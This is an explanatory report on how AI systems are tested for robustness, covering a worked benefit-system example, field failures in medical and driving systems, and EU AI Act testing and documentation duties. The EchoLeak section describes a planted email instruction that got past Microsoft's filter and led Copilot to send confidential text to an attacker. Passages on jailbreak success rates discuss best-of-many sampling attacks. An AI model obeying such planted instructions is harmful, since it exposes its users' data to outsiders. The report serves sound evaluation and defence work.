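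### Comparing two versions on the same cases

Suppose version 3 of the benefit system is right about 94 per cent of the 2,000 applications and version 4 about 95 per cent. Each figure has a margin of error of about one point, so the improvement might seem to be chance. But both versions processed the same applications, and the testers can use that. Only the applications on which the versions differ bear on the comparison. If version 4 corrects $b$ of version 3's mistakes and makes $c$ new ones, the 95 per cent interval for the difference is

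$$\frac{b-c}{n}\;\pm\;\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{\,b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

If version 4 corrects 35 mistakes and makes 15 new ones, the improvement is between 0.3 and 1.7 points, so it is probably real. If it corrects 110 and makes 90, the net improvement is the same, but the interval runs from −0.4 to 2.4 points. The authority should also look at the 90 applicants whom the old version got right and the new one gets wrong.

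### When can attack success rates be compared?

Two attack success rates may measure different things even when both come from the same model. Chouldechova and colleagues say that comparing two rates is meaningful only if they estimate quantities worth comparing and each is a valid measurement of its quantity.

One published comparison that they examine fails the first condition. The paper reported that its new jailbreak succeeded 89 per cent of the time against a Llama 2 model, while an established one succeeded 31 per cent of the time. But the established method got one reply to each harmful request, while the new one got 392 and a scoring program chose the most promising. A request with a 1 per cent chance of success on each try would have a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries. The two rates therefore can't show which method is better.

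A plain request, repeated enough times, can succeed almost as often as a sophisticated attack. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from another study and sent each one 50 times to a smaller Llama 2 model, at a high temperature and without any jailbreak. For 83 per cent of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. The best jailbreak in the original study had reached 88 per cent with a similar number of tries. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different judges, but it suggests that anyone who reports the best of many tries should also report the success rate from repeating the plain request.

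The same 160 requests raise a problem with the second condition. Some were harmless, such as a question about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, clearly would not in two, and was borderline in the other seven. Answering a harmless request is not a failure, but it can still raise a model's attack success rate.

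Official guidance doesn't yet settle how many tests are enough or what a failure rate means. NIST released a draft about fixed, automated tests in January 2026 and asked for comments on it in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. A further draft, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), concerns a different kind of study. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes adversarial testing and the interpretation of results.

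### Averages that hide the worst failures

A low overall error rate can hide a group of people for whom the system works badly. Suppose 4 per cent of applicants write by hand, and the system gets 30 per cent of their applications wrong but only 4 per cent of the others. The overall error rate is 5 per cent. In a test with 2,000 applications, only 80 are handwritten, so the 30 per cent error rate has a margin of error of ten percentage points. A test with 300 applications includes only 12 handwritten ones. If the system gets all 12 right, the testers can conclude only that its error rate for handwritten applications is below 22 per cent.

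To measure failure rates in small groups, testers can collect extra cases from them and report each group separately. They then need to weight each group by its true share when calculating the overall rate. Testers who look at many groups will probably find at least one that looks bad by chance. With 20 independent groups and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 per cent. A suspicious result therefore needs a second test with new cases from that group.

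In Humanity's First Exam, Gemini 4 Hydrogen got all 16 answers right in 68.9 per cent of families. That average combines 93.3 per cent for mathematics and rule-following with 47.9 per cent for vision. The vision figure is more relevant for a system that reads scanned forms.

Averages also count trivial and severe failures equally. Suppose one version of the benefit system needlessly sends 40 of 1,000 applications to a caseworker and wrongly refuses 2, while another needlessly sends 10 and wrongly refuses 10. The second makes fewer than half as many errors. But if the authority considers a wrongful refusal 20 times as bad as a needless referral, the weighted error total is $40+2\times20=80$ for the first version and $10+10\times20=210$ for the second. The factor of 20 is a judgement about harm that testers can't derive from the data, so the authority has to choose it, preferably before seeing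 the results.

Weights don't work well for the worst failures, because many small improvements could make up for one disaster. It is safer to give such failures their own limit, but they are often so rare that checking that limit with the rule of three would take more tests than anyone can run.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict rare failures from small tests. A model that gives a safe answer to a question may still have a small chance of giving a dangerous one if asked again. They measured this chance for each question, either by asking it many times or by using the model to calculate the probability of a particular dangerous answer. They then looked at how the highest chance among the questions grows as more questions are added.

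In their data, the highest chances of failure followed a pattern. Let $Q(n)$ be the chance of failure that only one question in $n$ reaches or exceeds. Each time $n$ grows tenfold, $-\ln Q(n)$ shrinks by about the same factor. Suppose the testers of the benefit system find that one application in 100 has at least a 0.1 per cent chance of a file mix-up, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1 per cent chance. The values of $-\ln Q$ are 6.9 and 4.6, so the factor is about two thirds. Applying it twice more gives 3.07 and 2.05. The testers would therefore expect the worst application in 10,000 to have about a 4.6 per cent chance of a mix-up, and the worst in 100,000 about 13 per cent.

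Jones and colleagues tested the method on older Claude models, mainly with requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest chance among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time. Across all their test sizes, 72 per cent of forecasts were that close, and 34 per cent were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the requests instead of only the riskiest, gave forecasts that were too low 72 per cent of the time.

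A factor of ten is a wide margin for a decision about safety, and the method doesn't provide an uncertainty estimate for each forecast. It fits its line to only the ten highest values, so a few unusual test questions can change the result. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts only up to about a thousand times as many questions as they had tested, whereas a popular model may answer billions. They also assumed that later questions come from the same source as the test questions and that attackers don't adapt.

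The method also needs failures that happen some of the time. Suppose the benefit system confuses two files only when the applicants share a name and a date of birth, and none of the 1,000 test applicants shares both with another applicant. The measured chance of failure is then zero for every application, so the testers have no line to extend.

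## Do test results predict failures in use?

A failure rate from a test is a forecast of the failure rate in use, and the obvious way to judge it is to compare the two. Few developers publish both. The cases below are documented well enough to ask which test would have caught the failure, whether that test existed, and whether anyone ran it.

### An eye-screening system that rejected too many photographs

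Google's first chance to try its eye-screening system in a real setting was in Thai clinics, where the system struggled. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics. To protect accuracy, the developers had designed the system to reject photographs below a certain quality. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Patients with rejected photographs had to visit a specialist at another clinic on another day. Some nurses lost time retaking or editing photographs they believed showed no disease.

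The accuracy seems to have held up in use. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a study of 7,651 patients in Thailand's national screening programme, found that a deep-learning system was 94.7 per cent accurate for disease that threatens sight. But accuracy could not predict how many patients would get a result at all. If a system rejects the photographs of 20 per cent of patients and is 95 per cent accurate on the rest, only 76 per cent of patients get a correct result.

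Testers could have found the problem by taking a few hundred unselected photographs from the clinics and counting the rejections. This test needs no new method and no expert to label the images. Google's researchers in effect ran it, but in working clinics with real patients. They still found the problem before a wider rollout, so the case also supports running small field trials.

### A sepsis model that did worse in other hospitals

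The Epic Sepsis Model warns hospital staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Epic Systems, a hospital-records software company, released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues tested it on about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Its AUROC was 63 per cent, compared with 50 for guessing and the 76 to 83 that Epic had reported. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, although it raised alarms in 18 per cent of all stays.

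*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that results elsewhere ranged from 47 per cent, which is worse than guessing, to 83 per cent. The table compares Epic's own AUROC figures with those of outside researchers, in per cent. The outside figures for the first two models are pooled estimates from *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*.

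| Model | Epic's figure | Outside figure |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, version 1 | 76 to 83 | 65 |
| Unplanned readmission | 73 | 70 |
| Sepsis, version 2 | 83 to 86 | 82 to 92 |

A change of hospital may explain only part of the first model's decline. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest two other causes. The model used antibiotics as a predictor, and some comparisons relied on non-clinical labels for sepsis. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually already suspects an infection, so a model that relies on the order can score well without providing new information.

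The right test was a trial on the adopting hospital's own patients, using a clinical definition of sepsis. This method was well known, and Epic had tested the model at three sites, but health systems commonly start using such tools without a local trial.

Version 2, from 2022, did much better when Wong and colleagues followed it through 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The old model, still running in the background, reached only 65 to 84 per cent on the same patients, so the improvement did not come from easier cases. All four health systems had tuned version 2 on their own past records, so the results don't show how well it works without tuning. The next table gives figures for each, in per cent except for the alarm threshold, which is a score from 0 to 100.

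| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 82 | 85 | 90 | 92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged visits that were sepsis | 13 | 26 | 25 | 20 |
| Sepsis cases left out of the study | 30.1 | 15.4 | 9.8 | 20.0 |

A threshold that works at one hospital may not work at another. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60 per cent of its cases, and probably far fewer.

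The last row comes from missing data. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so the study left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within that hour but had no blood count. If these patients count as missed, the model caught about 42 per cent of Michigan's cases instead of 60. Some of the excluded patients may have been so ill on arrival that doctors needed no warning.

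Version 1 lost more performance than most medical models do. In 2022 Alice Yu, Bahram Mohajer and John Eng reviewed 86 algorithms that read medical images and had been tested on outside data. Performance fell for 81 per cent of them, but only about half of the 86 lost five points or more, and about a quarter lost ten or more. A hospital should therefore expect a developer's figure to overstate performance somewhat, and can't tell without a local test whether its own drop will be large.

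### Cars in glare, floodwater and school-bus stops

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised) or FSD, relies on cameras to see the road and has software that should detect when they can't see well and warn the driver. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, examined nine crashes, one of them fatal, in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). In these crashes, FSD failed to detect conditions such as glare, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla concluded that a later update might have affected three of the nine.

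A graded fault test of the whole car could have caught this. Testers would increase the glare or fog in steps and record how far away the car still detects a vehicle ahead and how much warning the driver gets. NHTSA asked Tesla for much the same measurements in a July letter. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) covers detection distances in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, the delay before each alert, and any validation work from before or after Tesla's move to cameras alone in 2021. It is unclear from the public record whether Tesla ran such tests before release.

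In April 2026 an empty Waymo driverless car detected water on a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit, slowed down and drove on, according to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). A test of whether the car recognises unusual scenes would have counted this as a success. Only a test of how the car then responds would have shown the fault, and it is not publicly known whether Waymo had run one for deep water on fast roads. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and, as an interim remedy, restricted where and when its cars drive if flooding is likely. In June NHTSA (2026) acknowledged another Waymo recall, of 3,871 vehicles that might enter closed construction zones on freeways.

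Waymo's trouble with school buses is more informative, because the company tested a repair, which passed. In autumn 2025 some of its cars stopped for a school bus and then drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. The cars had long had a feature to keep them from blocking buses. Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that a software release dated 20 August had changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in its way. Because the software had changed rather than the buses, Waymo could probably have found the fault by replaying recorded school-bus stops with the new release, a routine method known as regression testing. The recall report does not say whether it did.

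Waymo installed the repair on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November, after what it called "successful validation". Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed its cars now handled these scenes better than human drivers, but the school district in Austin, Texas, told the regulator of five more incidents that month. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that a year later the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after it.

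Incident counts from before and after the repair cover periods of different lengths, so they can't show on their own that the validation was worthless. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the repair, and the repaired software had been on the road for about a year when the inquiry opened. If there were 20 incidents before the repair and 40 after it, two thirds would have come afterwards, but the monthly number would have fallen from ten to about three. The fleet may also have changed size. To judge the repair, an outsider would need to know how many stopped school buses the cars met in each period.

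### A planted instruction in an email

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is a well-documented case of hostile input in a widely used product. Copilot answers office workers' questions by searching their emails and files. Researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could email an employee instructions for Copilot and get them past Microsoft's filter for planted instructions by wording them as if for a human reader. If the employee later asked about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the email and follow the instructions. It would then put confidential text in a web address that the employee's browser opened automatically, sending the text to the attacker. Microsoft fixed the flaw before Aim Security published it in June 2025, and said that no customers had been affected.

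A fixed collection of known attacks might well have missed EchoLeak, because Aim Security wrote the email to avoid what the filter was built to detect. Aim Security found the flaw through what was essentially an adaptive attack on the whole product. A test that assumed the model was already hijacked could also have found it. Researchers had described this kind of attack in 2023, and Microsoft had built a filter against it, so the company knew of the threat. How thoroughly Microsoft tested the complete chain before release is not public.

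### Do better scores mean fewer failures?

Robustness scores can help a buyer choose between two systems without giving exact failure rates, as long as the system with the better score also fails less often in use. No published study seems to have ranked a group of deployed systems by robustness score and compared that ranking with their failure rates in the field, and the closest evidence is mixed.

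Epic's figures correctly ranked version 2 of its sepsis model above version 1, which it outperformed in all four health systems. By the same figures, version 1 was also better at its task than the readmission model was at predicting readmissions, but the pooled outside results reversed that order. The reversal is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two models predict different things and three of the five readmission studies had a serious risk of bias.

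In 2023 Alex Fang, Simon Kornblith and Ludwig Schmidt tested 19 image classifiers, with ImageNet accuracies from 57 to 83 per cent, on six datasets that other people had collected for practical purposes, such as identifying animals in photographs from automatic cameras. On several of these datasets, models with higher ImageNet scores did not consistently do better. The study measured accuracy, not robustness, and used datasets instead of systems in service. On robustness, Taori and colleagues had already found that a model's resistance to computer-generated damage does little to predict its resistance to natural shifts. The attacks that fooled road-sign models mostly failed on the commercial cars Wang tested.

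A test can also mislead because it leaves out the user. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes a study by Andrew Bean and colleagues in which chatbots identified medical problems with 95 per cent accuracy in the lab. But when nearly 1,300 people worked through written medical scenarios, those who used a chatbot named a relevant condition less than 35 per cent of the time, no better than those without one. Neither exam-style benchmarks nor simulated patients predicted these failures. The chatbots, which included GPT-4o, are now old, but newer ones also depend on what people choose to tell them. Testing the benefit system's recommendations without the caseworkers who read them would leave out the user in the same way.

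### Published failures are a biased sample

A list of failures can't show how well tests predict them, because successes rarely make the news. Suppose 250 systems take the same test. Fifty fail it and are never released, and ten of the 200 that pass later fail in public. If 30 of the 50 blocked systems would also have failed in use, the test cut the failure rate among released systems from 16 per cent to 5. A newspaper reader would see only the ten failures, all by systems that passed, and would wrongly conclude that the test is useless. The better a test is at blocking bad systems, the fewer of them remain in use to provide evidence that it works.

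Failures can also go unrecorded. Gaps in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a uniform search for relevant crashes, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. The agency opened its first school-bus investigation of Waymo after media reports of a single incident. Because Waymo's cars had driven 100 million miles and were adding about two million a week, NHTSA inferred in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that similar incidents had probably happened before.

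Reports seldom give the number of uses, and when they do, it is often the wrong number for calculating a failure rate. About 2.4 million Teslas had FSD, but dividing nine crashes by that number gives no useful rate, because the danger arises only when FSD is driving and visibility is poor. The regulator has since asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but that would still not show how many of those miles were in glare.

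The benefit authority can check the test's predictions better than an outsider can, because it holds every application, including those that cause no trouble. Before it switches to version 4, it could run the new version silently for three months while caseworkers decide as usual, as the hospitals did with the old sepsis model. Suppose the blur test predicted errors on 6 per cent of blurred applications, but in the silent run the system makes 45 errors on 500 blurred applications, or 9 per cent. Chance would rarely produce such a gap, so the blur test is too easy and the testers should revise it. Caseworkers make mistakes too, so a second caseworker should review every application on which the first caseworker and the system disagree, and a sample of those on which they agree.

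## What does the EU AI Act require to be tested and documented?

The EU AI Act will require the makers of high-risk AI systems to test them before release and keep records of how they did so, but it lets the makers choose the tests and the pass marks. The EU adopted the Act in 2024 and amended it in July 2026. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), contains the amended text.

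Most of the duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is whoever uses a system under its own authority in a professional activity. If a software company sells the benefit system under its own name, the company is the provider and the public authority is the deployer. If the authority had commissioned the system and ran it under its own name, the authority would be both.

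### Which systems are high-risk?

Annex III of the Act lists uses of AI in eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement. The benefit system falls under Annex III, which covers systems that public authorities use to judge whether people qualify for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce or reclaim those benefits.

A provider is exempt from the high-risk rules if its system poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. A program that sorted incoming post by type of form might qualify. The benefit system recommends a decision, so the company would struggle to argue that it doesn't materially influence the outcome. The exemption also does not cover any system that profiles people, and EU data protection law counts automated evaluation of someone's economic situation as profiling. A provider that relies on the exemption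 must document its reasons and register the system.

Annex I covers products that already have their own EU safety laws. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment before sale. This includes many medical devices. Cars are in a separate part of Annex I, and Article 15, the provision on robustness, does not apply to them directly. Instead, the Commission has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes certain technical rules for vehicles. The Act itself would therefore not oblige a carmaker to test its driving software in glare or floodwater.

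### Where the three kinds of input appear in the Act

Under Article 15, a high-risk system's accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity must each reach an "appropriate level" and stay consistent for the whole of the system's life. The article covers erroneous and adversarial inputs in separate paragraphs and does not mention out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs.

| Kind of input | Example from the benefit system | Where the Act covers it |
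|---|---|---|
| Erroneous | Coffee on a payslip | Article 15(4) |
| Adversarial | Hidden instruction in a landlord's letter | Article 15(5) |
| OOD | New form that asks for yearly income | Articles 10(4) and 13(3)(b)(ii), recital 75 |

Under Article 15(4), a system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its surroundings. Such faults would include a dropped page or an offline payroll register. The provider must take technical and organisational measures, and may use backups or fail-safe plans, such as sending unreadable pages to a caseworker.

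Article 15(5) covers attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. It lists adversarial examples among the attacks that providers must address where appropriate. The landlord's letter fits this description. An applicant who tampers with their own payslip is less obviously an unauthorised third party, because the authority invited them to send documents. Still, nobody authorised them to manipulate the result, so the company would be wise to test for both.

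The Act treats resistance to attack as cybersecurity, whereas machine-learning researchers usually call it adversarial robustness. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) traces the Act's split between robustness and cybersecurity to the Commission's first draft. The ethics guidelines that the Act builds on put resistance to attack under "technical robustness", and one of the Act's introductory recitals still does. A company that searched the Act only for the word "robustness" could therefore miss its duty to test against planted instructions.

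The wording also sets a stricter standard for errors than for attacks. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, which Nolte and colleagues read as defining the appropriate level of robustness. For attacks, a system only has to be "resilient", with solutions appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. They suggest this may be because a provider has more control over faults in its own system than over what attackers devise. Neither standard demands perfection, since Article 8 takes account of a system's intended purpose and the state of the art. But if the company could halve wrongful refusals on blurred scans by adding a cheap image filter, it would have trouble defending a version without one.

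The duties for OOD inputs come from several provisions read together. Article 10(4) requires the data used to train and test a system to reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use it, as far as its purpose requires. If the company sells to authorities across a country, test files from one town would probably not be enough. Article 42 adds an incentive, because a system trained and tested on data from its intended setting is presumed to comply with Article 10(4).

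Article 13(3)(b)(ii) requires the instructions for use to state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and that the deployer can expect. They must also describe any known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect those levels. Authorities revise their forms every few years, so a new form is foreseeable. The company could meet this duty by naming the forms it tested and warning that results on other forms may be worse.

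Recital 75 comes closest to naming out-of-distribution inputs. According to Tamponi and colleagues, it mentions "unexpected situations" alongside errors, faults and inconsistencies. Recitals explain a law but aren't strictly binding. Nolte and colleagues, however, match the robustness requirement in Article 15(4) to non-adversarial robustness, which includes distribution shift. This reading is reasonable because a form that no longer matches the training data is an inconsistency between the system and its surroundings. Even so, the Act doesn't specifically require an out-of-distribution detector or a test of whether the system abstains.

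The Act does have a rule for one cause of shift: if a system continues to learn in use, its provider must reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. For example, if the benefit system wrongly recommends refusing many self-employed applicants and then learns from the resulting decisions, those refusals become training examples. Nolte and colleagues point out that systems that don't learn in use can also change their surroundings, and that Article 15(1) may still oblige providers to address the effects.

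### Setting the pass mark before the test

Under Article 9(6), testing should help the provider choose measures to reduce risk, and it should ensure that the system performs consistently and meets the Act's requirements, including those in Article 15. Article 9(7) allows tests in real-world conditions but doesn't require them. Under Article 9(8), providers may test at any stage of development but must do so before release. Before testing, they must define metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's intended purpose.

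The benefit system's blur test has this form, with pass marks of at least 93 per cent correct recommendations and at most 1.5 per cent wrongful refusals. The Act doesn't explain what makes a threshold probabilistic, so the company should write down before testing whether a limit applies to the test sample or to future cases. Version 3, with 1.2 per cent wrongful refusals, met the limit only for the sample.

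Fixing the metrics in advance stops a provider from trying several and reporting the most flattering. Nolte and colleagues note that a model may look more robust under one measure of accuracy than under another, and call for research into such "robustness hacking". But Article 9(8) doesn't expressly stop a company from running informal trials and then setting the threshold just below what its system achieved. New test cases wouldn't solve this, because the pass mark would still be too easy. The requirement that thresholds suit the intended purpose is a better safeguard. The company would have to justify its limit of 1.5 per cent by the harm that wrongful refusals do to families, rather than by how well version 3 performs.

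Article 10 also requires test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. These conditions depend on the system's purpose, and a system that reads real post has to cope with damaged pages, so its test data can include blurred scans. It makes more sense to apply "free of errors" to the recorded answers than to the scans, so that testers don't mark a correct recommendation as wrong.

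### What goes into the file

Article 11 requires the provider to draw up technical documentation before release, keep it up to date and use it to show that the system meets the requirements. Under Article 18, the provider must keep this documentation available to national authorities for ten years. The AI Act's *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents. Seven of its points relate most directly to robustness, and the last column of the table shows what the company might file under each.

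| Point | What the provider must document | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 2(g) | Test procedures, test data, metrics, and signed and dated logs and reports | How testers blurred the scans, where the 2,000 applications came from, and the results |
| 2(h) | Cybersecurity measures | Limits on which files the language model can open |
| 3 | Capabilities and limits, accuracy for particular groups, foreseeable harmful outcomes, input specifications | The error rate for handwritten applications and the lowest usable scan quality |
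| 4 | Why the performance metrics are appropriate | Why testers count wrongful refusals separately |
| 5 | The risk management system | How the company decided which faults and attacks to test |
| 7 | Harmonised standards applied, or a detailed description of the solutions used instead | The company's own test method |
| 9 | The system for evaluating performance after release | A plan for comparing recommendations with caseworkers' decisions |

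Point 2(g) is the most demanding for testers. It covers "all test reports", so on its plain wording the company can't file the test version 3 passed and leave out two earlier ones it failed. Someone responsible must sign and date each report. The provider must also describe the main characteristics of the test data, which would let a reader notice that all 2,000 applications came from one office.

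Results of attack tests also belong under point 2(g), which requires the metrics used to measure compliance with the other requirements in the same part of the Act, including the cybersecurity requirement in Article 15. Point 2(h) covers only the security measures, so under that point a company could describe a filter for planted instructions without revealing how often attackers get past it.

Article 9(8) requires thresholds to be defined before testing, but Annex IV doesn't expressly require a dated record of them. It requires dates only on the test reports, so an assessor can't easily tell whether the company chose its 1.5 per cent threshold before or after it saw the 1.2 per cent result. A signed test plan dated before the test would show this and take little effort to produce.

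Neither Annex IV nor Article 15 sets a minimum score for robustness tests. Suppose one company requires its benefit system to be right on 93 per cent of blurred applications, and a competitor requires only 75 per cent. Both can provide all the documentation Annex IV requires. An authority that thinks 75 per cent is too low would have to argue that the competitor's system is not as resilient as possible, or that the remaining risk to applicants is unacceptable.

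The deployer receives the instructions for use, which must state the tested levels of accuracy and robustness. Providers of most Annex III systems must also upload these instructions to an EU database, much of which will be public. The exceptions include systems for law enforcement and border control. An advice centre for benefit claimants could therefore look up how well the company says its system handles poor scans, but not the test reports behind the claim.

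### Who checks the tests?

The provider of the benefit system checks its own compliance. Article 43 prescribes this procedure, called internal control, for all the areas in Annex III except biometrics. Under Annex VI, the provider must verify that its quality management system meets the Act's rules, examine its technical documentation to see whether the AI system complies, and verify that its development process and monitoring plans match that documentation. It then signs a declaration that makes it responsible for compliance. No outsider has to see a test report before release, although a national authority can later make a reasoned request for the provider to demonstrate that the system conforms.

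A provider of a biometric system, such as one that recognises faces in a crowd, can choose internal control only if it has applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications. A harmonised standard is a European standard cited in the EU's Official Journal, and a system that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. If the standards don't exist, or the provider applies only part of them, and it has no common specifications to follow instead, it must go to a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. The lack of a robustness standard therefore means that a face recognition system needs an outside assessor, but it doesn't change how the benefit system is assessed.

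Under Annex VII, a notified body examines the technical documentation and, where necessary, gets full access to the training and test data. It may ask the provider for more evidence or further tests. If it isn't satisfied with the provider's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself. It can get access to the trained model and its parameters, but only after other reasonable ways of checking have failed. Once it has issued a certificate, it carries out periodic audits and may test the system again.

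Notified bodies that assess medical devices and similar products have the same powers over the AI inside them, because Article 43 applies these parts of Annex VII to product assessments. An outside assessor could order a blur test for an AI system that reads X-rays, while the benefit system's provider decides whether its own blur test was hard enough. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other Annex III areas, but it must first consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

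A provider has to repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that it did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Replacing the benefit system's language model could easily qualify, because a new model may respond differently to the same faults and attacks. The provider can describe some updates in advance, and for systems that continue to learn in use, these planned changes don't count as substantial modifications.

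### Adversarial testing of the largest models

The language model inside the benefit system may come from another developer, which has separate duties if the model is general-purpose. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is capable enough for this category if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires developers of these models to conduct and document adversarial testing, using up-to-date methods, to find and reduce systemic risks. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026.

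These tests can't replace the company's own. A developer looking for systemic risks might study whether its model helps people make weapons, but never check whether a landlord's letter can get a benefit approved. Nolte and colleagues found no requirement for developers to make general-purpose models robust to noisy data or distribution shift. Once a company builds such a model into a high-risk system, Article 15 applies to the whole system. They argue that the provider must then assess each component as well as the system's overall performance. For the benefit system, that would mean testing the scanning software, the language model and the two together.

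### When the rules apply

As of December 2026, nobody has to comply with Article 15 yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply to Annex III systems from August 2026 and to Annex I products from August 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), published in the Official Journal on 24 July, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products.

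Systems already in service before the new date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly after it. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. If the authority starts using version 3 in 2027 and its design never changes significantly, applicants could wait until August 2030 before the Act requires anyone to have tested it. If the company redesigns the system in 2028, the duties apply from then on.

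The amended Act also lets smaller firms document their systems on a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. The original law offered this form to small and medium-sized enterprises, and the new regulation extends it to companies slightly above that size. The form simplifies how a firm presents the contents of Annex IV, but the firm must still carry out the tests in Article 9 and meet the requirements in Article 15.

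### Which standards exist?

Harmonised standards are meant to make the Act's general requirements concrete. In 2023 the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC accepted the Commission's request, M/593, to write them. Robustness is item 7 on the request's list, according to StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, a call for experts to join the work. The original deadline was April 2025. The table shows the progress of four relevant standards. The prefix "prEN" marks a European standard still in preparation.

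| Standard | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Harmonised standard since 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | Separate project since 4 August 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft, in an edition dated 1 July 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Listed as a draft |

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes EN 18286 as the first published standard in support of the Act. Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks regulation, dates its adoption to 12 July and reports that it became applicable in October, after a Commission decision appeared in the Official Journal. EN 18286 covers how to set up and maintain a quality management system, which Article 17 of the Act requires to include procedures for testing before, during and after development. Good procedures do not guarantee that the tests a company chooses, such as a blur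 test, are difficult enough.

Robustness is now planned as a separate part of the *AI trustworthiness framework* series. In 2025, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, from the German standards body, listed accuracy and robustness together as Part 2. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* now shows accuracy as Part 4, and DIN lists robustness as Part 5, with no draft yet. DIN still lists a draft of Part 2 as "Accuracy and robustness", but its summary describes a document about transparency, so it may not offer guidance on robustness tests.

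The robustness standard may not be ready when the rules start to apply. DIN gives two start dates for Part 2, May and September 2025, and dates the draft January 2027, 16 to 20 months later. At that pace, a draft on robustness would appear between December 2027 and April 2028, and the finished standard later still. The committee may be quicker, since it can reuse work from when robustness was part of the earlier document.

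The draft standard for attacks is prEN 18282. iTeh's *prEN 18282* (2026), a page from a seller of standards, links it to the AI Act. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, names prEN 18228 as the standard for AI risk management. Article 42 offers two other routes to a presumption of conformity for cybersecurity, through an EU cybersecurity certificate or through the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on digital products. Neither route gives a presumption for robustness to coffee stains or new forms.

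If standards arrive too late, the Commission may write common specifications. These also give a presumption of conformity, and a provider that doesn't follow them must show that its own solutions are at least as good. Until standards or common specifications exist, the provider has to design its own robustness tests and describe them in detail under point 7 of Annex IV. It can draw on international documents such as ISO/IEC 24029-2, which covers formal methods for neural networks, but these give no presumption of conformity unless the Official Journal cites them as European standards.

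### Are the rules too vague?

Tamponi and colleagues argue that Article 15 sets general aims without parameters, metrics or acceptable limits, so providers have to guess what they must demonstrate. Two honest companies could test similar systems quite differently, and a less scrupulous one could choose tests it knows it will pass. Nolte and colleagues also find that the Act requires "consistent" performance without explaining how much variation is allowed. It lists "model flaws" among the things security measures must address, but the term has no established meaning in machine learning.

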